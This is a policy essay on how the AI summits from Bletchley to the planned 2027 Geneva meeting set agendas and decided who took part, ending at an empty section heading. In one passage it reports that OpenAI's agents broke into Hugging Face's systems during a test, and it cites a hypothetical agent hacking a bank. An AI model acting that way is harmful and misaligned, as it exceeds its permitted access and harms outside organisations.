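# How expert summits shape AI governance, and who gets a say in them

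## The AI summits since 2023 and how a meeting can set an agenda

National governments have hosted a series of international summits on artificial intelligence since 2023. The first was at Bletchley Park in England, followed by summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The summits bring ministers and heads of government together with company executives, academics and civil society organisations such as unions, rights groups and charities. At each summit so far, governments have endorsed at least one declaration, though none is legally binding.

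The idea of a global AI summit predates the series that began in 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that a House of Lords committee suggested one in 2018, to be held in London by the end of 2019 and to address the ethical use of AI. The summit the UK held in 2023, four years after that deadline, was about the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

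| Place | Date | Host's name for the event | Approximate attendance | Endorsers of the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 150 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | no figure in the summit's texts | leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | over 1,000 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
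| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 600,000 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | planned | planned |

The attendance figures are rough and do not all measure the same thing. The Bletchley figure of 150 comes from the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts it at 100 and is also the source for the Paris figure. The New Delhi figure of 600,000 comes from the Indian government. That event included an expo with over 850 exhibitors, according to LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Landmark Global Declarations* (2026), so the figure probably includes a great many people who attended no meetings with ministers.

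The number of endorsers depends on when they are counted, because countries can join a declaration after the summit ends. New Zealand joined the Bletchley declaration almost a year later. For Paris, the list that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published has 60 names, while CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* gives 61 and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. The Indian government announced 88 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration on 21 February 2026 and 91 three days later, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) recorded, and the total had reached 92 by early March. The table uses the list of 89 names in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, from the Embassy of India, Belgrade (2026).

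### Why a meeting without legal power can matter

The host of a summit can set an agenda by deciding which problems people discuss and which solutions they consider, before anyone chooses between them. But nobody at a summit can pass a law for another country, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment made there faces no legal penalty.

Summits set agendas partly through vocabulary. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) located "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, together with some narrower systems that could cause harm. Six months later, ministers in Seoul used the same term when they planned to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier models would become severe. An official who sets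 out to govern frontier AI will look at the few companies that train the largest models, while one who sets out to govern automated decisions will look at the far more numerous welfare offices, landlords and employers. The Bletchley text mentions housing, employment and justice, but the work programme near its end concerns frontier risk. Later hosts can drop a term, though, and "frontier" appears in neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration.

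A summit's host also singles out certain people as experts. The British science ministry commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair a report on the state of the science, with a panel of advisers from the participating countries. In May 2024, the leaders in Seoul affirmed their intention to use such assessments to guide and align their policies (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Bengio was already well known, but within about six months the report led by one ministry's chosen chair had become a shared reference for more than two dozen governments. A scientist who thought the report addressed the wrong questions had no equivalent way to reach those governments.

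Summits can also set deadlines. In Seoul, sixteen AI developers promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks before the Paris summit. Six had fully met the commitments by the due date, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to a civil society tracker cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. That is a poor result, but the deadline at least made it possible to call a company late.

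Finally, officials can build on an existing text. The UK used Bletchley to present its new AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they aimed to form an international network for the science of AI safety, and they supported the creation of more institutes. The endorsers of the Paris text reaffirmed plans for a Global Dialogue on AI governance at the United Nations. It is hard to say how much of this the summits caused, since governments can also use them to announce what they had already planned. The case that summits affect legislation is even weaker. Several participants at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis, but Ritchie and colleagues noted in 2025 that the British government elected the year before had promised to regulate frontier AI development and had not yet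 done so.

### The working parts of a convening

A convening is a meeting whose host chooses its question, its participants and its form. The AI summits differ a good deal in size and mood, but their hosts have followed much the same sequence of steps.

The host first picks a question. The UK published five objectives on 4 September 2023, eight weeks before the guests arrived. According to the UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the first was to bring the guests to a common view of the dangers of frontier AI and of "the need for action". The guests could argue about which action to take, but the UK government had already assumed that some was needed. Switzerland has started earlier, with its cabinet, the Federal Council, setting the strategic direction on 12 August 2026, ten months ahead. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to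 carry it out. In the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government put the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs and promised that sponsors' money would not influence the agenda. Public consultations are due to follow, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes them as open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The Swiss say their framework leaves room for new developments, but the people they consult will be responding to a theme and two priorities that the government has already chosen.

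The host then chooses whom to invite, and may draw up more than one guest list. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from a second-day session at Bletchley on testing new models before release, lists only ten of the 28 countries represented at the summit, along with the EU and ten companies. China had endorsed the declaration the day before but is not among the ten. A group that a host selects for one afternoon can evidently last, since the same ten countries and the EU then made up the leaders' session in Seoul.

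Summit declarations are often nearly finished before the delegates arrive. On 10 February 2026, eight days before the dates set for the New Delhi declaration, EU officials sent member states a draft marked "revised", available as the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026). The draft left the number of countries blank and listed its endorsers as "A", "B" and "C", but the rest matches the adopted declaration almost word for word, apart from a few corrections of grammar and spelling. For the Paris summit, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that all member states had approved the EU's endorsement by the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. The text they approved already described the participants' discussions in the past tense.

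The draft was a revised one, so diplomats had presumably argued over an earlier version for weeks. But they did so by correspondence between governments, so anyone whose only access was a badge for the venue arrived too late to change the wording.

At the meeting, the host announces the declaration and any reports, institutes, funds and company promises that are ready. The UK announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa with several partners. India announced commitments by 13 developers of frontier models and more than $200 billion in expected investment. The host also writes the record of the meeting. The British summary of Bletchley covers the participants' discussions, including their disagreement over which risks to put first, and mixes in points that were "a priority for the UK itself, beyond its role as Chair".

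The last step is the handover to the next host. At Bletchley, the participants listed eight more ambitious policies to return to later, including a rule that developers prove a model safe before releasing it, and South Korea and France were already lined up as the next hosts. India co-chaired the Paris summit before holding its own. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in New Delhi the Swiss president confirmed Geneva for 2027 and said that Switzerland would work with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. The handover keeps the series going, but a new host has no duty to take up the old list and starts again with its own question.

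### Levels of access

Since influence is spread so unevenly over these steps, it means little to write that a group "took part" in a summit. It is more useful to ask which of five levels of access the group had:

- Attending: the group is in the building.
- Speaking: it has a slot in which the other participants can hear it.
- Setting the agenda: it helps to choose the question and the sessions.
- Drafting: it sees the text while the text can still change, and can propose wording.
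- Deciding: it can approve the result or refuse it.

The New Delhi summit shows how much the lowest levels can differ. It was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation. Yet Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, pointed out there that civil society had no place in the main discussions on the day the heads of the large technology companies attended. Alanoca and Okolo report that her own panel had the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

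The middle levels are harder to judge from outside. Before Paris, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months to map what AI governance needs and who already provides it. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes this work and explains that the co-chairs would not publish the group's review of existing initiatives because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify what organisations had declared about themselves. The late draft in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) still had a sentence about this mapping, but the final version replaced it with a vaguer one about taking note of discussions in other forums. The ten civil society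 organisations therefore had seven months of real discussion, which is far more than attendance, but others could still remove the only sentence that referred to it.

Only governments and intergovernmental bodies have decided on the summit declarations. The United States and the United Kingdom, for example, declined to sign the one in Paris.

Scales of this kind go back to Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser who published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in 1969. She had worked on federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, where officials used the word "participation" for very different things. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or cure residents, which Arnstein did not count as participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because residents may hear and be heard, but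 nothing obliges anyone to act on what they say. Residents hold power over decisions only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein objected that participation without a transfer of power lets officials claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit.

The five levels are ordered more loosely than the rungs of Arnstein's ladder, because they follow the stages of a meeting as well as the amount of power. The order is only approximate. An official who drafts a declaration in January may shape it more than a president who approves it in February, and may never attend the meeting. The right level for a person depends on why they are there, so a higher level is not always better.

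### Three reasons for including people

A host may invite people because they know something, because the decision affects them, or because the result will not last without their consent. Hosts tend to use the word "inclusive" for all three, but each reason leads to a different guest list.

If the aim is knowledge, the list can be short and need not represent anyone, as with Bengio's writing group. Its members need to be able to tell the governments something true that they would otherwise miss, and speaking or drafting is enough for that. People who aren't scientists can have such knowledge too. Someone who has spent a year contesting a wrong decision by an automated benefits system knows things about appeals that the system's designer may not.

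Affected communities are the people on whom an AI system is used, or whose work or living conditions it changes, whether or not they use it themselves. They have a moral claim to be heard, even if they have nothing new to report. There are far too many of them to attend a summit, so someone has to choose representatives, and governments tend to assume that they are the representatives. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders reasoned that AI will affect all states and that they should therefore include a wide range of stakeholders. But a state represents affected people poorly when it runs the AI system that affects them.

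If the aim is to secure consent, the people to invite are those who could wreck the agreement by staying out. The Bletchley plan for testing models before release depended on companies' willingness to hand the models over, which was reason enough to include ten of them in that session. Eight of the ten were American, so the absence of the United States from the Paris text mattered more than one missing signature out of sixty normally would. Choosing guests on this basis almost by definition favours the powerful, such as laboratories that can withhold their models, over people with nothing to withhold, such as a claimant refused benefits. Consent given at a summit is also a weak guarantee if only six of sixteen companies fully keep their promise.

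More than one of these reasons can apply to the same guest, so a host can easily invite someone for one reason and take credit for another. If a host wants a rights group's evidence, giving the group ten minutes to speak and a place to send documents may be enough. But if the host then presents those ten minutes as the voice of the people the technology affects, Arnstein's complaint applies.

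## How hosts choose the question: the aims of each AI summit

### Bletchley and frontier AI

The British government planned its 2023 AI Safety Summit to cover only a small part of AI safety. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines the term broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. By that definition, a faulty program that stops someone's benefits is a safety problem. But the government limited the summit to frontier AI and a few single-task systems that might also be dangerous. It focused on the risks of misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people who are supposed to direct it.

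The government had five objectives for the two days:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action
2. a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
4. areas for joint research on AI safety, including ways to evaluate models and new standards
5. a showcase of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world

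Frontier AI covers only the best models of the day, so a model drops out of scope as it ages, even though by then more people may be using it or having it used on them.

The government dealt with the remaining harms in one paragraph. It wrote that it did not want to minimise misinformation, bias and discrimination, or mass automation, but considered existing international processes and each country's own policies the best place to address them. It pointed to international work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7, whose members were writing guidelines for AI developers through the Hiroshima AI Process. For domestic policy, it cited its white paper on AI regulation.

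This choice of question largely settled which evidence was relevant. People who want to know what the most capable models might soon do need tests of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, or forecasts of how capabilities will grow with computing power. Evidence from ten years of appeals against a welfare algorithm won't help them, however many people the algorithm has harmed, because it isn't a frontier model.

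The evidence in turn determined who counted as an expert. In 2023 the companies that trained the largest models held much of it, and some academics and small research groups had the rest. The UK planned to invite countries, companies, academics and civil society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area". That criterion was reasonable, but it didn't cover people who had spent those years on other issues, such as police use of facial recognition.

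The preparatory reading had the same slant. The UK government's summary of the summit lists a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, which the government published a week beforehand. Two days later, seven developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published their safety policies, and the government published a guide to emerging safety processes. A good part of the participants' reading thus came from the companies whose models they were about to discuss.

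The first day had eight roundtables, whose chairs' notes are in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Four were about the risks of misuse, sudden leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The last of these included elections, crime, online safety and global inequality. All four were limited to frontier AI, so they didn't cover older systems, such as one used in a benefits office. At the other four, participants discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do, but no roundtable was about what people harmed by AI should be able to do.

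Some of the guests pushed against these limits. Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford, chaired the roundtable on society, whose participants concluded that known frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They took the word "existential" from the debate about future AI and applied it to harms that the host had meant to leave to others. They also wanted governments to bring a wide cross section of citizens, including young people, into bodies such as advisory boards. A little of this reached the participants' list of eight policies for later summits, where election interference came seventh and a fair distribution of AI's benefits and harms came last.

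The scientific report that Bengio chaired also carried this scope into the evidence for later summits. The report's subject later became general-purpose AI, and it covered bias and jobs as well as biological weapons. That widened the scope considerably but still left out most welfare algorithms, because they are not general-purpose AI.

### How the aims moved after Bletchley

Each later host kept some concern for safety and put other aims beside it.

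| Summit | The host's official aims or themes |
|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety; innovation; inclusivity |
| Paris, 2025 | Public interest AI; the future of work; innovation and culture; trust in AI; global AI governance |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Human capital; inclusion for social empowerment; safe and trusted AI; resilience, innovation and efficiency; science; democratising AI resources; economic development and social good |
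| Geneva, 2027 | AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all; trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI |

South Korea and the UK jointly hosted the Seoul summit, which was originally meant to be a "mini virtual summit" between two larger ones. In their declaration, the leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as interdependent goals, though they still wrote a good deal about safety. Inclusivity here mostly meant sharing the benefits of AI with more countries and people, which had been the last item on the Bletchley list.

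The French government made a sharper break when it replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the summit's name. The Swiss ministries responsible for communications and foreign affairs (UVEK and EDA) reviewed the series when deciding whether to host a summit. In their internal papers, *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), officials described Paris as a summit about using AI in the public interest worldwide and presenting France as a centre of innovative technology. Public-interest AI means roughly the data, models and tools that serve needs such as medicine, farming or climate research, including those that companies have little commercial reason to build. But the officials recalled governments outbidding one another with investment promises in the hundreds of billions. They singled out the speech by US Vice President JD Vance, who said his government would do everything it could to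 defend American leadership in AI.

The Indian government organised its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi around seven themes, which it called "chakras" (Sanskrit for "wheels"), and three principles: people, planet and progress. Much of this was about access. Participants at Bletchley had raised the problem that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI and still feel its effects, but it was a side issue there. India made it one of the main questions, under the heading of democratising AI resources such as computing power and data. A government with few advanced chips may reasonably worry more about being left out than about losing control of a model it could never afford to train.

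Four of the five objectives at Bletchley concerned safety. Safety was then one of three goals in Seoul, one of five themes in Paris and one of seven in New Delhi, if trust in AI counts as safety. Counting headings is a crude measure, because a host can give one heading far more time than another, but the decline in safety's share of the agenda is clear enough.

Critics of Bletchley had wanted governments to enforce existing law against harms that were already happening, but no later host made this a theme of its own. As the summits focused less on safety, hosts took up work, inclusion and the public interest, but much of the attention that safety had received went to investment and economic growth.

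### What a host wants for itself

The Swiss papers also give an unusually frank account of why a government wants a summit at all. In June 2025, UVEK and EDA set out five purposes for one in Geneva:

- to show off Swiss research and industry
- to act as a bridge-builder between rival powers
- to strengthen Geneva as a seat of international organisations
- to discuss AI as a public good in the home of the Geneva Conventions
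- to get Swiss firms and public bodies to use more AI

The third aim was partly defensive, because the officials worried that UN headquarters wanted to move digital policy to New York, that Gulf states were courting international organisations and that American cuts were shrinking the city's institutions. The fourth aim includes concerns about discrimination, opaque decisions and the misuse of sensitive data. All of these aims are legitimate reasons for hosting a conference, but only some have much to do with which AI risks deserve attention.

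The Swiss government decided to seek to host the summit, and began raising money for it, before announcing its priorities. By the time of a progress report some months later, the ministries had been promised 2.5 million francs by cantons, companies, foundations, civil society institutions and universities. Most of these funders could not have known exactly what they were paying for, so it is less likely that they promised money to secure a particular agenda. However, they were in contact with the organisers while the agenda was still open.

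Switzerland's stated aims for the 2027 Geneva summit changed between 2025 and 2026. *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025), an article from the export promotion agency Switzerland Global Enterprise, named human rights and fundamental rights as one focus. In July 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, announced the two current priorities, prosperity and trustworthy use, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. The Federal Council confirmed them in August under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Rights are no longer listed separately, though they may well come up under trustworthy use.

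Outsiders had some chance to comment before July. In April, the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace published its *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) to inform the planning of the summit. The roadmap draws on a roundtable and 55 written submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers. The consultation took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they have heard but not reveal who said it. This makes it easier to speak openly but hard to tell whose proposals the government took up. Rösti wants a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, as Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported from the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance.

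### The case for a narrow question

The British government's most practical argument was that time was limited. Its summit would last two days, and each topic a host adds to such a meeting leaves less time for the others. The government also planned for around 100 participants, a limit it thought necessary for "a small and focused discussion".

A narrow question was also practical because few companies trained frontier models. The host could bring into one room most of the people able to change how those models were trained. No host could do that with everyone who uses automated decisions.

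Another argument is that if governments have only a few days together each year, they might do best to spend them on problems that they can't solve alone. A country can regulate its own landlords by itself, but it has much less control over a model that a company trains abroad and offers everywhere. Participants at Bletchley noted that a system built in one country can spread quickly to others, and that nobody can withdraw an openly released model once it turns out to have dangerous capabilities.

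The UK also argued that others were already dealing with the harms it had left out, so its summit should complement their work, not duplicate it. This is only partly convincing, because the G7 was already working on advanced AI too, and by the time of the summit it had published principles and a code of conduct for the organisations developing it. But China, which is not in the G7, came to Bletchley. The narrow question may have made the meeting possible, since China and the United States would probably find it easier to agree about biological weapons than about what counts as discrimination.

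Finally, defenders of the narrow scope could argue that a government that waits for certainty about loss of control may act too late. Participants in the roundtable on that risk judged that existing models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But they also found too little evidence to rule the danger out, and thought that greater restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable in the near term.

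### The objections and the British replies

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit, Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, spoke at the American embassy in London. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could threaten humanity and demanded global action. She then described threats that already felt existential to the people facing them. When an elderly man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy whose citizens can't tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI safety should cover the full range of these risks.

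Harris's argument works well against the British use of the word "safety", since each of her examples fits the UK's own definition. It is weaker as an argument about what the summit should have discussed, because the healthcare algorithm and the facial recognition system need not involve a frontier model, and the United States could act on both without consulting Britain or China. The speech also showed that a powerful guest who dislikes the host's question can put a different one to the press at her own event, as Harris did the day before she attended the summit.

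Civil society participants had no such stage, so they wrote a joint statement, published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. Its 12 signatories were seven organisations and five individuals who had attended the summit. Schaake signed, as did Chinasa Okolo, who later wrote the critical study of the summit circuit with Alanoca. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed, so the dispute was not simply between people who worry about the future and people who worry about the present.

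The signatories began with the harms of existing systems, from software that sets workers' pay to automated decisions about benefits. They argued that a decade of evidence on such harms already existed, along with much of the expertise needed to tackle them. The British government never denied that these harms were serious. It replied that other processes would handle them, which is a good answer only if they do. The Council of Europe finished its treaty on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, but states have some choice over how they apply it to private companies. The UK had proposed in its white paper to rely on existing regulators without a new law. The signatories also wanted governments to start by enforcing existing laws, but they wanted new powers, sanctions and routes to redress as well.

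Their second argument does not depend on present harms being worse than future ones. They wrote that a society without the institutions and laws to deal with today's problems will be badly prepared for tomorrow's. A regulator that has learned to investigate a hiring algorithm, for example, would be better placed to investigate something more dangerous. The UK answered that governments could work on current and frontier risks at the same time. Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, made this point in a speech before the summit, and the government's summary of the summit records the same view. The government also described its new AI Safety Institute as exploring all the risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control. But in February 2025, about 15 months after the summit, a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

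The signatories also objected to leaving so much to the companies, which they said should not "mark their own homework". They wanted binding rules, and research independent of industry, with regulators and researchers setting the terms of access to data. Participants in the roundtable on developers, which a British minister chaired, came close to this view, agreeing that company policies were only a baseline and no replacement for government standards and regulation. The UK started with voluntary measures because they could begin quickly, while people were still learning about the technology. It also offered public testing through the new institute, but that testing was voluntary and fell well short of what the signatories wanted.

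Their last complaint was that only a small part of civil society had been invited, and that they could not stand in for all the communities that AI affects. More than 100 organisations had made a similar complaint in an open letter before the summit. The UK replied that the meeting had to be small, but that its wider engagement would cover other issues. It pointed to a ministerial roundtable with civil society groups, question-and-answer sessions on social media and four events with partner organisations. Those four events took place between 11 and 25 October, more than a month after the government had published its objectives. By then, people could comment on how to meet the objectives, but it was too late to change them.

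### Frontier risks and present harms in 2026

In 2023, both sides could more or less agree that frontier risks lay in the future and that present harms came from simpler systems. The Bletchley roundtable on loss of control described current AI as "relatively easily controlled" because it needed a human to prompt it, generally failed at planning over time and could do little in the outside world. The participants expected future models to improve in all three respects. Less than three years later, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

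Defenders of the narrow scope can fairly claim that they foresaw something like this and put it on the agenda early. But such an incident also harms an outside organisation, which then needs what the civil society signatories were asking for, such as legal liability, a way to seek redress and a regulator that can impose sanctions. A government that had treated those as a separate and less urgent subject would have had little to offer the victim.

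Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados, raised the same problem at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, she said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. She also wanted the ability to switch off a system to be a condition of buying it. Her example involves an autonomous frontier system, so it belongs with the risks that the UK chose for Bletchley. It would also be a present harm to the bank's customers, caused by a foreign company over which their government has very little say.

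Independent testing is now a shared demand too. Civil society groups worried about everyday harms called for it in 2023, and Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, did so in 2026 because of extreme risks. In Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, he complained that developers still largely test their own models and argued that no rules will hold without independent measurement. He compared what he wanted from Geneva with the international rules for nuclear energy, dangerous chemicals and the largest banks.

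Andrey belongs to a group of politicians trying to change the question for the next summit. In October 2026, members of all six parliamentary groups called for it to focus on global AI risks, as Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reported. They thought Switzerland should do more than host well, and wanted more resources and an explicit goal with results that others could check. Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party also pointed to automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

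The government rejected a separate motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it shared some of the concern behind it, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). It was then willing to accept the cross-party group's motions, without giving a reason. The motions would have Switzerland use the Geneva summit to work towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, as cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reported. Switzerland would also support an international network for shared safety standards and independent evaluation. The National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, had yet to vote on the motions. Rösti has said he wants only minimal international regulation.

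If the motions pass, Geneva will return partly to the subject of Bletchley, with firmer aims. This would help in cases like the bank in Barbados, where a frontier model does the damage. It would do much less for the people in Harris's speech, because the standards would apply only to the most capable models, and a facial recognition system far from the frontier can still get an innocent man imprisoned.

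## Who is invited and what access they get

### Counting the guests at Bletchley and Seoul

By the eve of the Bletchley summit, 120 governments and organisations had confirmed that they would attend. The UK government listed 46 from academia and civil society, 40 from industry, 27 governments other than the UK, and 7 multilateral organisations, such as the UN.

At least two of the 46 belong in other categories. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a government body that funds research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, was also one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), the transcript of a parliamentary hearing held a week later. Cohere for AI was the research arm of Cohere, a company that also appears under industry. Moving ARIA to governments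 and Cohere for AI to industry leaves 44 names under academia and civil society, which is still the largest category.

| Category | Bletchley, official list | Bletchley, two names moved | Seoul, official list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 (38%) | 44 (37%) | 9 (18%) |
| Industry | 40 (33%) | 41 (34%) | 18 (36%) |
| Governments | 27 (23%) | 28 (23%) | 20 (40%) |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 (6%) | 7 (6%) | 3 (6%) |
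| Total | 120 | 120 | 50 |

A stricter count would move more names. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights is a body of the African Union, and the British government listed the Technology Innovation Institute, from Abu Dhabi, under academia for Bletchley but under industry for Seoul. Two of the industry names could arguably move the other way, since EleutherAI is a non-profit research group and the Omidyar Group is largely philanthropic. Moving all four would leave the total for academia and civil society at 44.

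The government's decision to count academics and civil society together matters much more. Removing the four doubtful names from the original 46 leaves 42, of which 24 are universities, academies or research institutes. Only the other 18 are civil society in the narrower sense of charities, think tanks, campaign groups and funders, though someone else might classify two or three of them differently. That is 15% of the whole list and less than half the number for industry. Many of the 18 are think tanks or research groups. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased facial recognition, probably comes closest to representing people harmed by automated systems. The list includes no trade union or consumer organisation.

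The participant list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) is less than half as long as the Bletchley list. Industry's share stayed roughly the same, but the share for academia and civil society halved. That group has nine names, of which four are academic institutions and five are civil society organisations. Eight governments from the Bletchley list are missing, including Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, so Rwanda is the only African country listed and there are none from Latin America. However, ministers from 27 countries endorsed the Seoul statement, and Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) write in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the same 28 participants took part as at Bletchley. Either the official list is incomplete or some governments endorsed the text without attending.

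Counts of organisations also don't show how many seats each one had or how long anyone spoke. About 150 people came to Bletchley, so if all 120 organisations attended, most must have sent only one person, while a government may have sent a minister and several officials. The University of Oxford appears three times, once under its own name and twice through its departments. A charity at a roundtable on the first day counts the same as a company that met the Prime Minister on the second.

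### Disputes over the Bletchley guest list

In UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, Clifford attributed the limit to Bletchley Park's small size as well as the wish for a focused discussion. He expected a rough split between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. If he meant a quarter each, civil society fell well short of its share.

He also wanted to limit the invited companies to those building the most powerful models. Tech Monitor reported his argument that these companies should face greater scrutiny, while companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate. Ekaterina Almasque, an investor, objected that the summit needed start-ups as well. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, feared a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry".

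The organisers later relaxed both limits, and the companies included Sony, Salesforce and the defence firm Helsing. The UK had to turn many groups away because the venue was small, but that doesn't explain why Sony had a place and no trade union did.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Rishi Sunak an open letter complaining about this. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included American, European and international union confederations, human rights organisations such as Amnesty International and Liberty, consumer groups, academics and members of the House of Lords. At least two signatories, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, were also on the summit's guest list.

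The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI and was letting a few large companies shape the rules. They wanted those communities to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley and in the work that followed. On the five levels of access, this means at least speaking and probably some influence over the agenda. But the signatories didn't explain who would represent the communities or who would choose the representatives, and by then the host could change little before the summit opened. Cantwell-Corn mentions in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that the three coordinating groups were to speak at a separate forum in London the next day, so the unions had a platform that week, but the ministers they wanted to influence were going to a different event.

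The invitation to China caused a different dispute, and much of the criticism came from Sunak's own Conservative party, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). It had recently emerged that police had arrested a Conservative parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. Liz Truss, a former Prime Minister, asked Sunak to reconsider. She argued that no reasonable person expected China to abide by anything agreed at the summit, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, said the UK could not keep the public safe from AI while excluding one of the leading nations in the field, HuffPost UK reported.

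Sunak and Cleverly wanted China at the summit because an agreement without it would achieve less. Truss objected that China's consent would be worthless. The organisers partly avoided the problem by dividing the second day into two tracks. Clifford told the committee that the Prime Minister chaired one on security cooperation, for "like-minded countries only" and AI companies, while the technology secretary chaired another for ministers from all 28 countries. China joined the second track and supported the scientific report that came out of it, but was not in the first, where the countries present agreed the plan for testing models before release.

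Clifford denied any disagreement with China about testing. He said that Chinese AI companies had no customers in the West and Western ones had none in China, and that such intrusive testing needed governments with shared values and a history of security cooperation. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, pointed out that the two markets might not stay separate. China thus had the highest level of access to the declaration and none to the testing plan. A guest's access can evidently depend on which text is under discussion, and a list of attendees can't show that.

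### Paris and the closed main event

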